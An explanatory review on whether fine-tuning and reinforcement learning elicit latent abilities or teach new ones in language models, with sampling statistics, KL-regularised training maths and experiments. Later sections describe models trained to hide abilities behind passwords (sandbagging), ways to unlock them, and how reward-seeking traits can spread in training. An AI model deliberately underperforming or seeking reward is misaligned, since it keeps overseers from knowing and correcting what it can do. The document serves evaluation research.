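# Can fine-tuning bring out a behaviour that the pre-trained model never showed?

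## What the question means and what "no trace" can show

Fine-tuning is any further training of a language model that has already learned to predict text. Sometimes the model then shows abilities that nobody had seen in it before. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave a small model a family of programming puzzles, and it failed all 128 tries at each puzzle. After further training with rewards, it solved the whole family.

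The ability may have been there already, but too weak for 128 tries to find, until training made it common, or training may have added an ability the model lacked. Researchers call the first elicitation and the second teaching, or capability creation. The question is whether fine-tuning only ever elicits or can also teach. It is hard to settle because the evidence that an ability was missing is usually just a run of failures. Here, the starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, had also already been trained to follow instructions, so its failures are only indirect evidence about the pre-trained model.

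### Where a model's answers come from

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any text so far, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_t p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

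A model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a question, and the probability of a behaviour is the sum of the probabilities of all the answers that count as that behaviour. The softmax, the usual formula for token probabilities, never gives a token exactly zero, so every answer that tokens can spell has some probability, though it may be extremely small. "The model never showed it" can therefore mean only that the behaviour was too improbable to appear in the samples somebody took. A model's effective support is the set of behaviours that would appear in a feasible number of samples.

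Pre-training sets most of these probabilities. The developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and adjusts it, token by token, to make the actual next token more likely. The resulting pre-trained model, or base model, does little except continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base model Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, an online gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with the full course of later training, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops. Both models had the fact, but only Tülu 3 responded as if it were answering a question.

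The several kinds of later training differ in where their training text comes from. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same training objective as pre-training but applies it to example answers, called demonstrations. People or a stronger model can write these, so they can contain material that the model being trained would never have produced. Preference training uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. In the older method, a separate reward model learns from the pairs how to score answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO), now common, trains the language model directly on the pairs without a separate reward model.

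In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own sampled answers, and only the scores come from outside, from a reward model or an automatic check such as a set of software tests. If every sampled answer to a puzzle scores zero, the usual algorithm has no better answer to favour, so the model learns nothing from that puzzle. Sun and colleagues avoided this problem by first giving partial credit for each test that a program passed.

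Lambert has long described all this later training as elicitation, meaning that it amplifies useful behaviours the base model already has. He points to OLMoE Instruct, a small open model whose average on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 when its developers redid only the later training. But he now expects the elicitation view to hold only for light training recipes, because the largest developers spend a growing share of their computing power on reinforcement learning.

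Fine-tuning on enough examples of a behaviour will teach it, so the literal answer to the title question is yes. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, trained GPT models on 100 billion tokens of public code to make Codex. With one try per problem, GPT-3 solved none of their 164 programming problems and Codex solved 28.8%. Starting from a pre-trained GPT made training faster but gave no better result than starting from scratch, so the ability must have come almost entirely from the code. Researchers still disagree about fine-tuning with few examples, or with data that do not contain the behaviour at all.

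### Can do and tends to do

"Behaviour" can mean either a capability, which is what a system can do, or a propensity, which is what it tends to do (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*). Training can change the two separately. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that assigns staff to tasks. It may be able to find the most productive allocation and still choose worse ones because of a bias about age or gender.

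In their mathematics, more of a capability never lowers the chance of success. That chance is $\sigma(a(\theta - b))$, where $\theta$ is the system's ability, $b$ the difficulty of the task, $a$ the steepness of the curve and $\sigma$ an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. For a propensity, success needs $\theta$ to lie between a lower and an upper limit, so they multiply a rising curve by a falling one. For example, a model does badly on a question about gambles if it is either reckless or timid.

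The distinction between ability and propensity matters here because propensities are easy to change. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues shifted them in either direction in six families of models by prompting alone. A base model whose training text included plenty of abuse can write abuse. If fine-tuning leads it to insult every user, it has gained a new tendency but almost certainly not a new ability. If the model has never solved a particular puzzle, however, it may lack the ability to do so.

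### Four reasons for seeing nothing

A behaviour that does not appear when testers try a model on some task may simply be rare. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that a typical test set has hundreds or thousands of prompts, while models in use process billions a day. They found that many prompts have a small chance, often below 1%, of producing an unwanted answer, even when the model refuses nearly every time. A thousand-prompt test would probably miss a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 queries, but that behaviour would appear about 100,000 times in a billion queries.

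The behaviour may also depend on a prompt that nobody tried, in which case taking more samples from the wrong prompt won't help. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. A tester who used only that introduction would have underrated those models. Greenblatt and colleagues created the same situation deliberately by training models to perform well only when the prompt contains a password.

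A pre-trained model may also have the parts of a behaviour without being able to combine them. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) uses questions like "What is the nationality of the director of Film X?" One search finds the director, and a second search has to use the name that the first one returned. A model might manage each search when asked for it but still fail to chain them. There is no sharp line between this case and one where the behaviour is merely rare. If a solution takes six steps and the model gets each right one time in five, independently of the others, it gets all six right about once in 15,600 tries. Tests of the single steps would reveal the parts, but a test of the whole task would probably record no successes.

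Finally, the behaviour may be absent. For example, if an election was held after the model's training text ended, no prompt will get the model to name the winner, except by a lucky guess or when the prompt gives the name away. Fine-tuning on news reports of the result would clearly teach the model something new.

A latent ability and a missing one look the same from the outside. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a model can start with the same score in either case, and that training can raise the score in both.

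Greenblatt and colleagues define terms for part of this question. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality answers across a representative set of inputs for the task. It possesses the capability if it exhibits it under some "reasonable" prompt, one that does not itself supply the ability. For translating French words, a reasonable prompt could tell the model to imitate a professional translator but could not include a French–English dictionary. If such a prompt exists but a developer or auditor does not know it, the capability is hidden from that party. They concede that this definition makes it difficult to show that a model does not possess a capability, since a better prompt might always exist. The definition also leaves out abilities that no prompt brings out but a little fine-tuning would, which are the subject of much of the dispute.

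### What a run of failures rules out

The standard yardstick for repeated tries is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers to a problem is correct. To estimate it, Chen and colleagues draw $n$ samples, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute for each problem

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

before averaging over problems. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of $k$ samples that contain no correct answer. With one success in 200 samples, for instance, half of all sets of 100 include it, so pass@100 is 0.5. The tempting shortcut is to take the observed success rate, 0.005, and work out $1 - (1 - 0.005)^{100}$. That gives 0.39, and on average the shortcut comes out too low.

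Pass@k helps separate two kinds of improvement that accuracy alone doesn't distinguish. Zhai and colleagues observe that a rise from 30% to 60% could mean that a model solves new problems, or that it more reliably solves ones it sometimes solved before. With a large $k$, the weaker model can succeed on problems it solves only occasionally, but it can also succeed by luck. Ten random guesses at a four-option question include the right answer 94% of the time, so success at large $k$ is good evidence of ability only where guessing is very unlikely to work.

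A count of zero only puts an upper limit on how often a behaviour occurs. If the behaviour has probability $p$ on each independent sample, the probability that $n$ samples all miss it is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives the upper limit at 95% confidence. For 128 samples, the limit is about 2.3%.

| Chance per sample | Chance that 128 samples all miss it | Samples for a 95% chance of seeing it |
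|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 27.6% | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 88.0% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 98.7% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.99% | about 3 million |

Success rates this low occur in practice. Chen and colleagues show three example problems on which a single Codex sample succeeds with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. On the last problem, 128 samples would all fail slightly more than half the time.

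Pooling results across problems strengthens the evidence if the problems are equally hard. Sun and colleagues tested the starting model on 100 puzzles, and it failed at least 12,800 times in total. If its success rate was the same on every puzzle, that rate was probably below one in 4,000. If the rates differed, a few puzzles could have had rates near 1% and still gone unsolved.

Training also samples many more answers than testing does. Sun and colleagues drew 768 answers at each step of reinforcement learning, 16 for each of 48 prompts. A behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 answers would nearly always be missed in a test of 128 samples, but it would appear about once every 13 training steps, and training could then strengthen it.

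The same arithmetic applies to claims about limits. Zhai and colleagues define a model's capability boundary as the set of problems it would solve at least once under unlimited sampling. Read literally, that set includes practically every problem, because the softmax gives every answer some probability, so training could hardly enlarge it. In practice, they sampled 64 attempts per problem from their starting model, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and 64 failures are still consistent with a success rate of up to 4.6%.

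All these bounds hold for one prompt and one way of sampling. Temperature, which makes token probabilities more even when high and less even when low, affects the results. For one mid-sized Codex model, the best value was 0.2 for a single try and 0.8 for a hundred. Chen and colleagues also used a common shortcut that keeps only the most likely tokens at each step, up to 95% of the total probability, and discards the rest. An answer that needs a discarded token will then never appear in any number of samples, even though the model itself gives it some probability.

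A tester who knows the exact wording of an answer can feed it to the model and compute its probability, however small, instead of counting how often it appears in samples. Jones and colleagues did this for particular harmful sentences. But the result covers only one wording, and a behaviour can usually be expressed in a great many.

Medicine has the same difficulty when no trial participant suffers a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for reviewers of medical studies, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied, and for how long. For more than about 30 patients, it recommends the rule of three, which puts the upper limit on the side effect's rate at $3/n$ after $n$ clean results. This formula accounts for the number of patients but not for how carefully the researchers searched. For language models,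 the search is the harder part because it includes choosing the prompts.

### Why it matters for safety

Suppose a developer tests whether a model can help with making a chemical weapon and finds no sign that it can. Donoway and colleagues point out that if the ability is latent, people with few resources may be able to bring it out with little data and computing power. If the ability has to be taught, they would first need to get the missing information, which is a higher and more predictable barrier. The difference matters most for models with downloadable weights, because anyone can fine-tune them and the developer cannot recall them.

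Testers can fine-tune a model themselves before testing it, and Greenblatt and colleagues report that major AI companies plan to do this. A clean result is then stronger evidence, but a positive one is harder to interpret, because the training examples may have taught the model the ability that the test finds. And if fine-tuning can create harmful behaviour that the starting model had no trace of, even a perfect test of that model would not show whether the versions that companies and users later train from it are safe, so each version would need its own test.

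## What the mathematics of training allows

Developers who train a language model with rewards usually also penalise it for moving far from the model they started with. As Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, write it, the goal for a single prompt is

$$\max_q\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[R(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_0)$$

Here $p_0(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$ before training, $q(y)$ is its probability afterwards, and $R(y)$ is its reward. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(q(y)/p_0(y))$ over answers drawn from $q$. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. The number $\beta$ is the penalty per unit of divergence. Li and Liu take $p_0$ to be the pre-trained model. In practice, it is the model at the start of this stage of training, which has often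 already learned to follow instructions.

### The best outcome a reward can produce

This goal has an exact solution. Define a new distribution

$$q^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting it into the goal gives $\beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q^*)$. The first term does not depend on $q$, and the second is highest when $q$ equals $q^*$, so $q^*$ is the optimum.

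Training to the optimum multiplies each answer's existing probability by a factor that depends on its reward. An answer with a probability of exactly zero stays at zero, however large its reward. This is the simplest mathematical argument for the view that training with rewards can only strengthen existing behaviour.

A softmax gives every answer a probability above zero, even in a network with random weights, so pre-training is also reweighting in this sense. Any softmax model $q$ is the optimum of KL-regularised training from any other softmax model $p_0$ with the reward $R(y) = \beta\log(q(y)/p_0(y))$, where $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty. Since all training "only reweights" in this sense, the description cannot distinguish eliciting a behaviour from teaching it. It is more useful to ask how small the behaviour's starting probability was and what it took to raise it.

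Suppose a behaviour has starting odds of one in a million, its reward is 1 higher than the alternatives', and $\beta$ is 0.05. At the optimum, its odds are multiplied by $e^{1/0.05} = e^{20}$, or about 485 million, which makes them about 485 to 1. The penalty for switching to it almost completely is about $0.05 \times \ln(1{,}000{,}000)$, or 0.69, which is less than the extra reward.

The result depends heavily on $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is only about 22,000, and the behaviour would occur in one answer in 46. At about 0.072, it would occur in about half of answers. Li and Liu point out that a threshold like this can make a change in behaviour look sudden, even if training has only amplified something rare. A jump in a benchmark score is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned something new.

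### Why training may never get there

The formula describes where training would end if it reached the optimum. To get there, the model has to produce the behaviour during training, because only its sampled answers are scored. At Sun and colleagues' 768 answers per step (16 per prompt), a behaviour that occurs in one in a million answers would appear about once every 1,300 steps. A run of 300 steps would have roughly a one-in-five chance of producing it.

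What happens to the other steps depends on the algorithm. A common one is group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares answers to the same prompt with each other. For a group of sampled answers with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, it gives each answer an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative ones less likely. If all 16 answers fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. (Programs add a tiny number to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) The rewards from that group then have no effect on the model, and only the penalty, if there is one, changes it, by moving it back towards its starting point.

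If one of the 16 responses in a group succeeds, the mean reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is about 0.242. The success gets an advantage of about 3.9 and each failure about −0.26. When half the group succeeds, each success gets an advantage of only 1. GRPO therefore reinforces a rare success strongly, but only if the group contains one.

One success is also rarely enough. Suppose that each success doubled the behaviour's probability. The first would take about 1,300 steps on average and the second another 650. The whole rise in probability would take about 2,600 steps, half of them before the first success.

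An experiment in *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) has this pattern. Qu used supervised fine-tuning to teach three small models two operations on strings of digits, then tested them on puzzles that chained the operations. All three models did the single operations almost perfectly but failed all 64 tries at each of 150 test puzzles. After GRPO training that rewarded only complete solutions, the two Qwen models still solved none, while Gemma-3-1B solved 48% on the first try, averaged over three runs.

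According to the training logs, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training puzzles at least once before GRPO, with 64 samples per puzzle. The improvement probably came from these rare successes, of which there may have been as few as six in 128,000 answers. The experiment doesn't prove this, because the three models also differ in other ways, but it does show that 9,600 failures on test puzzles can be a poor guide to what a model will learn in training.

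### What a demonstration changes

Supervised fine-tuning does not have to wait for a success. The difference comes from one identity. If only answer $y$ earns a reward, and that reward is 1, the expected reward is simply $p(y)$, and its gradient (the direction and strength of the push on the model's parameters) is

$$\nabla p(y) = p(y)\,\nabla\log p(y)$$

The term $\nabla\log p(y)$ is the update that supervised fine-tuning would make if $y$ were a demonstration. Reinforcement learning makes the same update on average, but multiplied by the probability of sampling $y$. If $y$ is a single token with probability $p$, supervised fine-tuning raises its score with strength $1-p$, and reinforcement learning raises it with strength $p(1-p)$. When $p$ is one in a million, the first strength is almost 1 and the second is about one millionth.

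In supervised training, demonstrations give a model solutions it would otherwise have to find by sampling, but these demonstrations can come from the model itself. For example, a developer could sample millions of answers from a model, keep the few that pass a check, and train the model on those.

For this reason, Li and Liu reject the common idea that supervised fine-tuning imitates while reinforcement learning discovers. When reinforcement learning beats supervised fine-tuning on ordinary demonstrations, the advantage may come from rare successes missing from the demonstrations. It would be fairer to compare reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on answers selected using the same reward.

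They also fit supervised fine-tuning into the reweighting formula by working out which reward would produce the demonstrations' distribution. That reward becomes infinite as the starting probability goes to zero, and they take this as the boundary between elicitation and creation. But the reward grows only logarithmically as the probability falls, so no boundary separates a rare answer from a much rarer one. With $\beta$ at 0.05, making a one-in-a-million answer nearly certain takes a reward of about 0.7, and a one-in-a-trillion answer takes about 1.4.

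Training can also make a model much more likely to give the solution to one puzzle without teaching it the skill to solve the next. Whether the model improves on other puzzles depends on how changing its parameters for one prompt affects its answers to different prompts.

### How training on one prompt changes another

The reweighting formula treats each prompt separately, as if a developer could adjust the answers to one question and leave all others alone. A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt. After a small training step on answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the change for another answer $y'$ to another prompt $x'$ is approximately

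$$\Delta\log p(y' \mid x') \approx \eta A\,\nabla\log p(y' \mid x')\cdot\nabla\log p(y \mid x)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $A$ the advantage. The dot product measures how far the two answers depend on the parameters in the same way. If it is positive, rewarding one makes the other more likely. If it is negative, rewarding one suppresses the other.

So a behaviour can become common on a prompt where it has never appeared in a sample or earned a reward. In the example above, suppose training on easier prompts raised the chance of success on the hard ones from one in a million to one in a thousand. At 768 answers a step, successes would then appear in most steps, and GRPO could reinforce them. Gemma's improvement on the test puzzles also depended on learning that transferred from other prompts, since all its rewards came from training puzzles.

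This weakens any argument that a model can't learn a behaviour because it gets no reward signal for it. If all sixteen attempts at a puzzle fail, the puzzle contributes nothing to that training step, but what the model learns from other examples may still bring it closer to solving the puzzle.

### Effective support and four regimes

Qu uses a model's effective support to judge what it can reach in practice. Li and Liu use a broader version, accessible support, which also accounts for the developer's limits on computing power and on divergence from the starting model. They distinguish four regimes.

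| Regime | The behaviour in the starting model | What training has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration-covered elicitation | Common in ordinary samples | Make it more reliable |
| Tail reweighting | Rare, but present in a large number of samples | Find the rare successes and reinforce them |
| Barrier-crossing discovery | Depends on a chain of unlikely steps that sampling seldom completes | Change how the model builds answers, for example through search or rewards for single steps |
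| Unsupported | Out of reach for the current model, budget and method | Bring in new data, tools or another way of learning |

Li and Liu count the first two regimes as elicitation. Creation begins where training has to change what the model can reach.

How hard it is to get a rare behaviour from a model depends on the procedure as well as on the starting probabilities. If a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each one right one time in five, sampling whole solutions would take about 95 trillion tries on average to produce a correct one. With the same probabilities and a checker that can confirm each step, the model can keep a correct partial solution and retry only the next step, which takes about five tries per step, or 100 in all.

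By Li and Liu's criterion, this is a new capability, because the training needed the checker to produce it. One could reply that the model could already perform every step and only failed to keep going long enough. The classification also depends on the developer's sampling budget. A behaviour that occurs once in a million answers is within reach for a developer who can draw ten million automatically checked samples per prompt, but not for one who can draw only a thousand. The same training run could count as elicitation for the first developer and creation for the second.

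That is a difficulty for a theory of what a model "has", but less of one for safety, where the practical question is what a particular person could bring out with the means available to them. Li and Liu present accessible support as a diagnostic idea but give no single way to measure it, and their paper contains no experiments. Their four regimes help sort explanations, but they cannot be used to predict which regime applies.

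### Formal limits and where they stop

*The Invisible Leash* (Wu et al., 2025) gave the limit on training with rewards its best-known name. The paper starts from the premise that a model trained on its own samples cannot be rewarded for an answer it has no chance of producing. This is plainly true when the probability is exactly zero, but a softmax model gives every answer a probability above zero, so the argument needs a version that holds for small probabilities.

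The divergence penalty limits how common training can make a behaviour. If we divide all answers into those that show the behaviour and those that don't, the KL divergence between the two-way splits before and after training cannot exceed the divergence between the full distributions. If a behaviour starts at one in a million answers and training keeps the divergence at or below 1 nat, the behaviour can reach at most about 10% of answers. For it to reach half, the divergence must be at least 6.2 nats.

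The penalty does limit how far the model can move, but only loosely for long answers. Divergence adds up over the tokens of an answer, so 6.2 over 1,000 tokens is only about 0.006 per token. A model can therefore stay very close to its starting point at each token and still take up a behaviour that it almost never showed before. If a developer sets $\beta$ close to zero, the penalty has little effect, and the remaining obstacle is the difficulty of finding successes.

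Two other theoretical papers from 2025 address that difficulty through coverage, roughly the probability that the starting model gives to good answers. According to Qu's summary, *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues) shows that coverage affects how well several later procedures recover good answers, and that the usual pre-training loss alone does not fully predict this. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi) connects coverage to how much computation exploration needs.

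Two models can have the same pre-training loss, which is the average of $-\log p$ on the correct text, and still differ in how many problems they can solve with repeated sampling. Suppose one model gives the right answer a probability of 10% on each of 100 problems. A second gives it 40% on 90 problems and about one in 2.6 million on the other ten. Their average losses are equal. With a few dozen samples per problem, the first model will almost certainly solve nearly all of them. The second will almost certainly fail on those ten problems, each of which would take it about 2.6 million samples on average.

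Results about coverage support both sides of the dispute. They explain why reinforcement learning stalls when coverage is poor, but they also suggest that, when coverage is adequate, a reasonable amount of training can turn a success rate too low to notice into a reliable ability. They do not set a permanent limit on what training can achieve, because coverage changes as the model trains.

Developers often train models in ways that break another assumption of the pessimistic reading, that the model has to find complete successes, on the same prompts, from what it already knows. Partial credit, which Sun and colleagues used, removes the need for complete successes. Its effect is surprisingly strong in GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the reward. If one program in a group of 16 passes three of ten tests and the others pass none, its advantage is 3.9, the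 same as if it had passed all ten. But training then reinforces whatever passed those three tests, even if it leads away from a full solution.

A curriculum, which starts with easy problems and moves on to harder ones, relaxes the assumption about prompts. After each stage, the model has better coverage of the next stage's problems than the original model had. Twenty successive tenfold increases in the odds would raise them by a factor of $10^{20}$, although sampling the original model would never have found the final behaviour. A curriculum works only if learning at each stage carries over to the next, which the reweighting formula does not guarantee.

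Tools give a model information it lacked. Zhai and colleagues used rewards to train their instruction-tuned model to answer questions that need two searches in sequence. With 64 tries at each of 100 such questions, the trained model solved 81 and the starting model 77. The trained model solved five questions that the starting model missed, but failed one that the starting model solved. If training had made no difference, a split at least this uneven among six changed results would occur about 22% of the time, so this is weak evidence that training expanded what the model could do. Both models had the same search tool, so access to outside information alone cannot explain the gap.

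Zhai and colleagues conclude that training expanded what the model could do, but they describe the mechanism as reweighting strategies that the starting model already had. These statements are compatible because shifting probability among existing strategies can let a model solve a question within 64 tries when it could not before.

### Why some traits spread

The same mathematics applies to tendencies, such as a habit of flattering the user or of reasoning about how the grader will score an answer. *Physics of RL*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sets out a simple model for the second of these, which it calls reward-seeking. Let $p$ be the share of answers that show the trait, $s_1$ the average reward of those answers and $s_0$ the average reward of the rest. The overall average reward is

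$$\bar R = p\,s_1 + (1-p)\,s_0$$

and the push on the trait's log-odds is $p(1-p)(s_1-s_0)$. A trait spreads if the answers that show it score better, and the push is weak while the trait is rare. At one in a million it is about 10,000 times weaker than at one in a hundred. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes such dynamics as "rich-get-richer".

Training can reinforce a trait that does not cause the higher reward. When a score depends only on the final result, GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If the only successful answer out of 16 contains flattery, that training step reinforces the flattery along with the solution. The effects of such accidents tend to cancel out over many samples, but the effect of a steady correlation between the trait and success does not.

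A rare trait also competes with everything else the model is learning. While reward-seeking remains rare, the model improves at the task in other ways, so $s_0$ rises and the gap may close before the trait has spread. Training in many different environments changes this outcome. In the post's simulations, skills specific to one environment transfer poorly, whereas reward-seeking transfers well, so it is reinforced across environments. The rarer the trait is at the start, the more varied the environments must be for it to become dominant.

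These results depend on the toy model's simplifying assumptions: every answer is either reward-seeking or not, transfer between environments is additive, and reward-seeking helps on average. A commenter on the post objected that arithmetic also transfers well between tasks and has nothing to do with seeking reward. On this view, varied training favours general methods of any kind, including harmless ones that compete with reward-seeking.

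*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, takes the approach beyond toy models. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and they tested it on several models and training set-ups. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking. A trait too rare to notice before training could therefore become more common under varied training and disappear under narrow training, even with the same starting model.

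## Experiments with abilities hidden on purpose

An ability that a model has but doesn't show looks the same from the outside as one it lacks, so some researchers give a model an ability and then hide it. They know the ability is there because they can bring it out at will, so they can test whether an elicitation method finds it without their help.

Greenblatt and colleagues hide abilities in password-locked models, which perform well only when a password surrounds the prompt and otherwise imitate a much weaker model. The password gives no help with the task, so the gap between the scores with and without it measures the hidden ability. They grade an elicitation method by how much of this gap it closes.

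### Building and opening the locks

Greenblatt and colleagues started with pre-trained models of about seven billion parameters. For most tasks, they fine-tuned one copy of a model to do the task well. They then trained a second copy to imitate the first when given the password and to imitate a small Pythia model otherwise. They had also fine-tuned the small model on the first copy's answers, because without this it often made no real attempt at the task.

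Each stage used separate problems: 10% to train the weak model, 40% to lock the strong one, 30% for elicitation and 20% for testing. A locked model therefore couldn't pass the test by recalling answers from an earlier stage.

| Task | Locked model | Model imitated without the password | Good demonstrations needed to recover most of the ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | Often one |
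| Mathematics problems | Deepseek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B | Often one |
| Explaining errors in code | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | Few, but a large gap remained |
| Multiple-choice exam questions | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | A few hundred |

On the tasks with long answers, 512 demonstrations worked little better than four. A multiple-choice answer is only one letter, so each example gives the model less to learn from and is easier to memorise.

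One worked solution can't contain the skill needed for hundreds of other programming problems, so most of that skill must have been in the locked model already. The weak model, Pythia-1B, was still a poor programmer after training on the strong model's answers to about 380 coding problems, but the comparison is rough because Pythia-1B is a much smaller model.

The locked model's critiques, or explanations of code errors, fell short because of the demonstrations it was trained on. The strong model had learned to write critiques partly through preference training, which gave better results than imitating the reference critiques used as demonstrations. When Greenblatt and colleagues used the strong model's own critiques instead, the locked model came very close to its score with the password. Demonstrations from the weaker Llama 7B also raised the locked models above Llama 7B's own level, but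 often left them far below their performance with the password, however many examples they trained on.

Training on demonstrations from one part of a locked task often unlocked the rest. Demonstrations from a single area or difficulty level of mathematics restored performance on all areas and levels, and when a model was locked on both code and mathematics, demonstrations of one also helped with the other. The results for exam questions varied by subject. Training on one area could unlock others even when each had its own password, although separate passwords hid the ability less well. Demonstrations from a subject outside the locked set were much less effective.

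Greenblatt and colleagues also tried elicitation with rewards alone. In one method, they had the model answer 640 problems, trained it on the best 64 answers, and repeated this for 50 rounds. This recovered most of the hidden ability on code and critiques. It worked less well on mathematics, where the locked model imitated Pythia-1B and so rarely produced a correct solution to reinforce. When the locked model output random tokens without the password, reinforcement learning recovered nothing, even though the password still unlocked the full ability.

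### A wrapper around the old ability

An earlier study, *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), helps explain why so little training can be enough. The researchers trained small models from scratch on artificial tasks, so they knew what the pre-training had contained. In one experiment, a model learned to count letters in strings, and 99.9% of its counting examples asked for the letter "a". They then fine-tuned it to count "b" in strings where "b" always appeared exactly once more than "a".

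The model could succeed by counting "a" and adding one, and several tests suggest that it did. After gentle fine-tuning, removing only 5 to 15 neurons restored much of its ability to count "a". A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations, could still recover the number of "a"s. The small added transformation, which Jain and colleagues call a wrapper, had changed the model's answers but left the old computation largely in place.

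They then tested whether fine-tuning could delete an ability from models that write children's stories. They pre-trained models on stories that included plot twists, fine-tuned them to stop writing twists, and finally trained them to write twists again. A control model's pre-training data contained no stories with twists. The table compares it with two fine-tuned models that started from the same low rate of twists.

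| Steps of training on twists | Stories with a twist: two models that had learned twists earlier | Stories with a twist: control model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% and 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 44% and 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 81% and 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 81% and 75% | 81% |

The models with earlier experience relearned faster, but the control had caught up by 3,000 steps. A reader who saw only the last row could not tell whether fine-tuning had revived an old ability or taught a new one. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests small samples, so the exact differences are weak evidence.

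If fine-tuning adds only a wrapper, password locks made by fine-tuning may be unusually easy to open. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this with small models (18 million parameters) that had to apply a chain of simple functions to four digits. Some models learned all the functions before acquiring the lock, while others trained from scratch on locked data, so that the ability and the lock developed together. The locks in the second group also opened. These models needed two to four times as many demonstrations to reach the same level, but the number was still small. This makes the main results more credible, although a model this small on a toy task is weak evidence about a large model trained on much of the internet.

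### Harder locks and conflicting replications

*The Elicitation Game* (2025), by Hofstätter and colleagues, compared several ways of recovering abilities locked behind a password, on code generation and on multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. It also introduced a harder lock based on circuit-breaking, which trains a model's internal activations, as well as its answers, to differ when the password is missing. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) report in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* that Hofstätter and colleagues could recover hidden abilities with prompting and fine-tuning but not with steering vectors. On code, only fine-tuning worked.

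Le and colleagues confirmed the result for fine-tuning on eleven password-locked models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. On school science questions, it recovered between 90% and 103% of the gap. Their own method, which changes activations and leaves the weights alone, recovered 94% to 101%, so they dispute the verdict on steering. At a few selected layers, they find the direction $v$ (of length 1) that separates the model's average activation with the password from its average without it. They then replace each activation $h$ with

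$$h - (h\cdot v)\,v + t\,v$$

where $t$ is the average position along $v$ when the password is present. An ordinary steering vector adds a fixed amount to wherever the activation happens to be, while this edit sets its position. That matters because the lock works like a switch. In the model they examined most closely, accuracy stayed low until the position crossed a threshold and then rose steeply.

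This is better evidence than successful fine-tuning that the ability was already there, because the edit is the same for every question and so can't supply the answers. Edits along random directions recovered almost nothing. An outsider would still need some examples of the model performing well, which in the main experiments came from using the password.

The circuit-broken lock gave a different result. On the version that Le and colleagues built, no method, including fine-tuning, recovered more than 19% of the gap. The ability was certainly still present, because the model scored within four percentage points of its original level when given the password.

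*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) found almost the reverse in locked Mistral models from *The Elicitation Game*, both base and instruction-tuned. On the ordinary password locks, fine-tuning on a few demonstrations reached average accuracies of only 18% to 39%, while putting solved examples in the prompt, or writing the start of the model's answer, reached 50% to 58%. But on the circuit-broken version of the base model, fine-tuning reached 55% to 58%.

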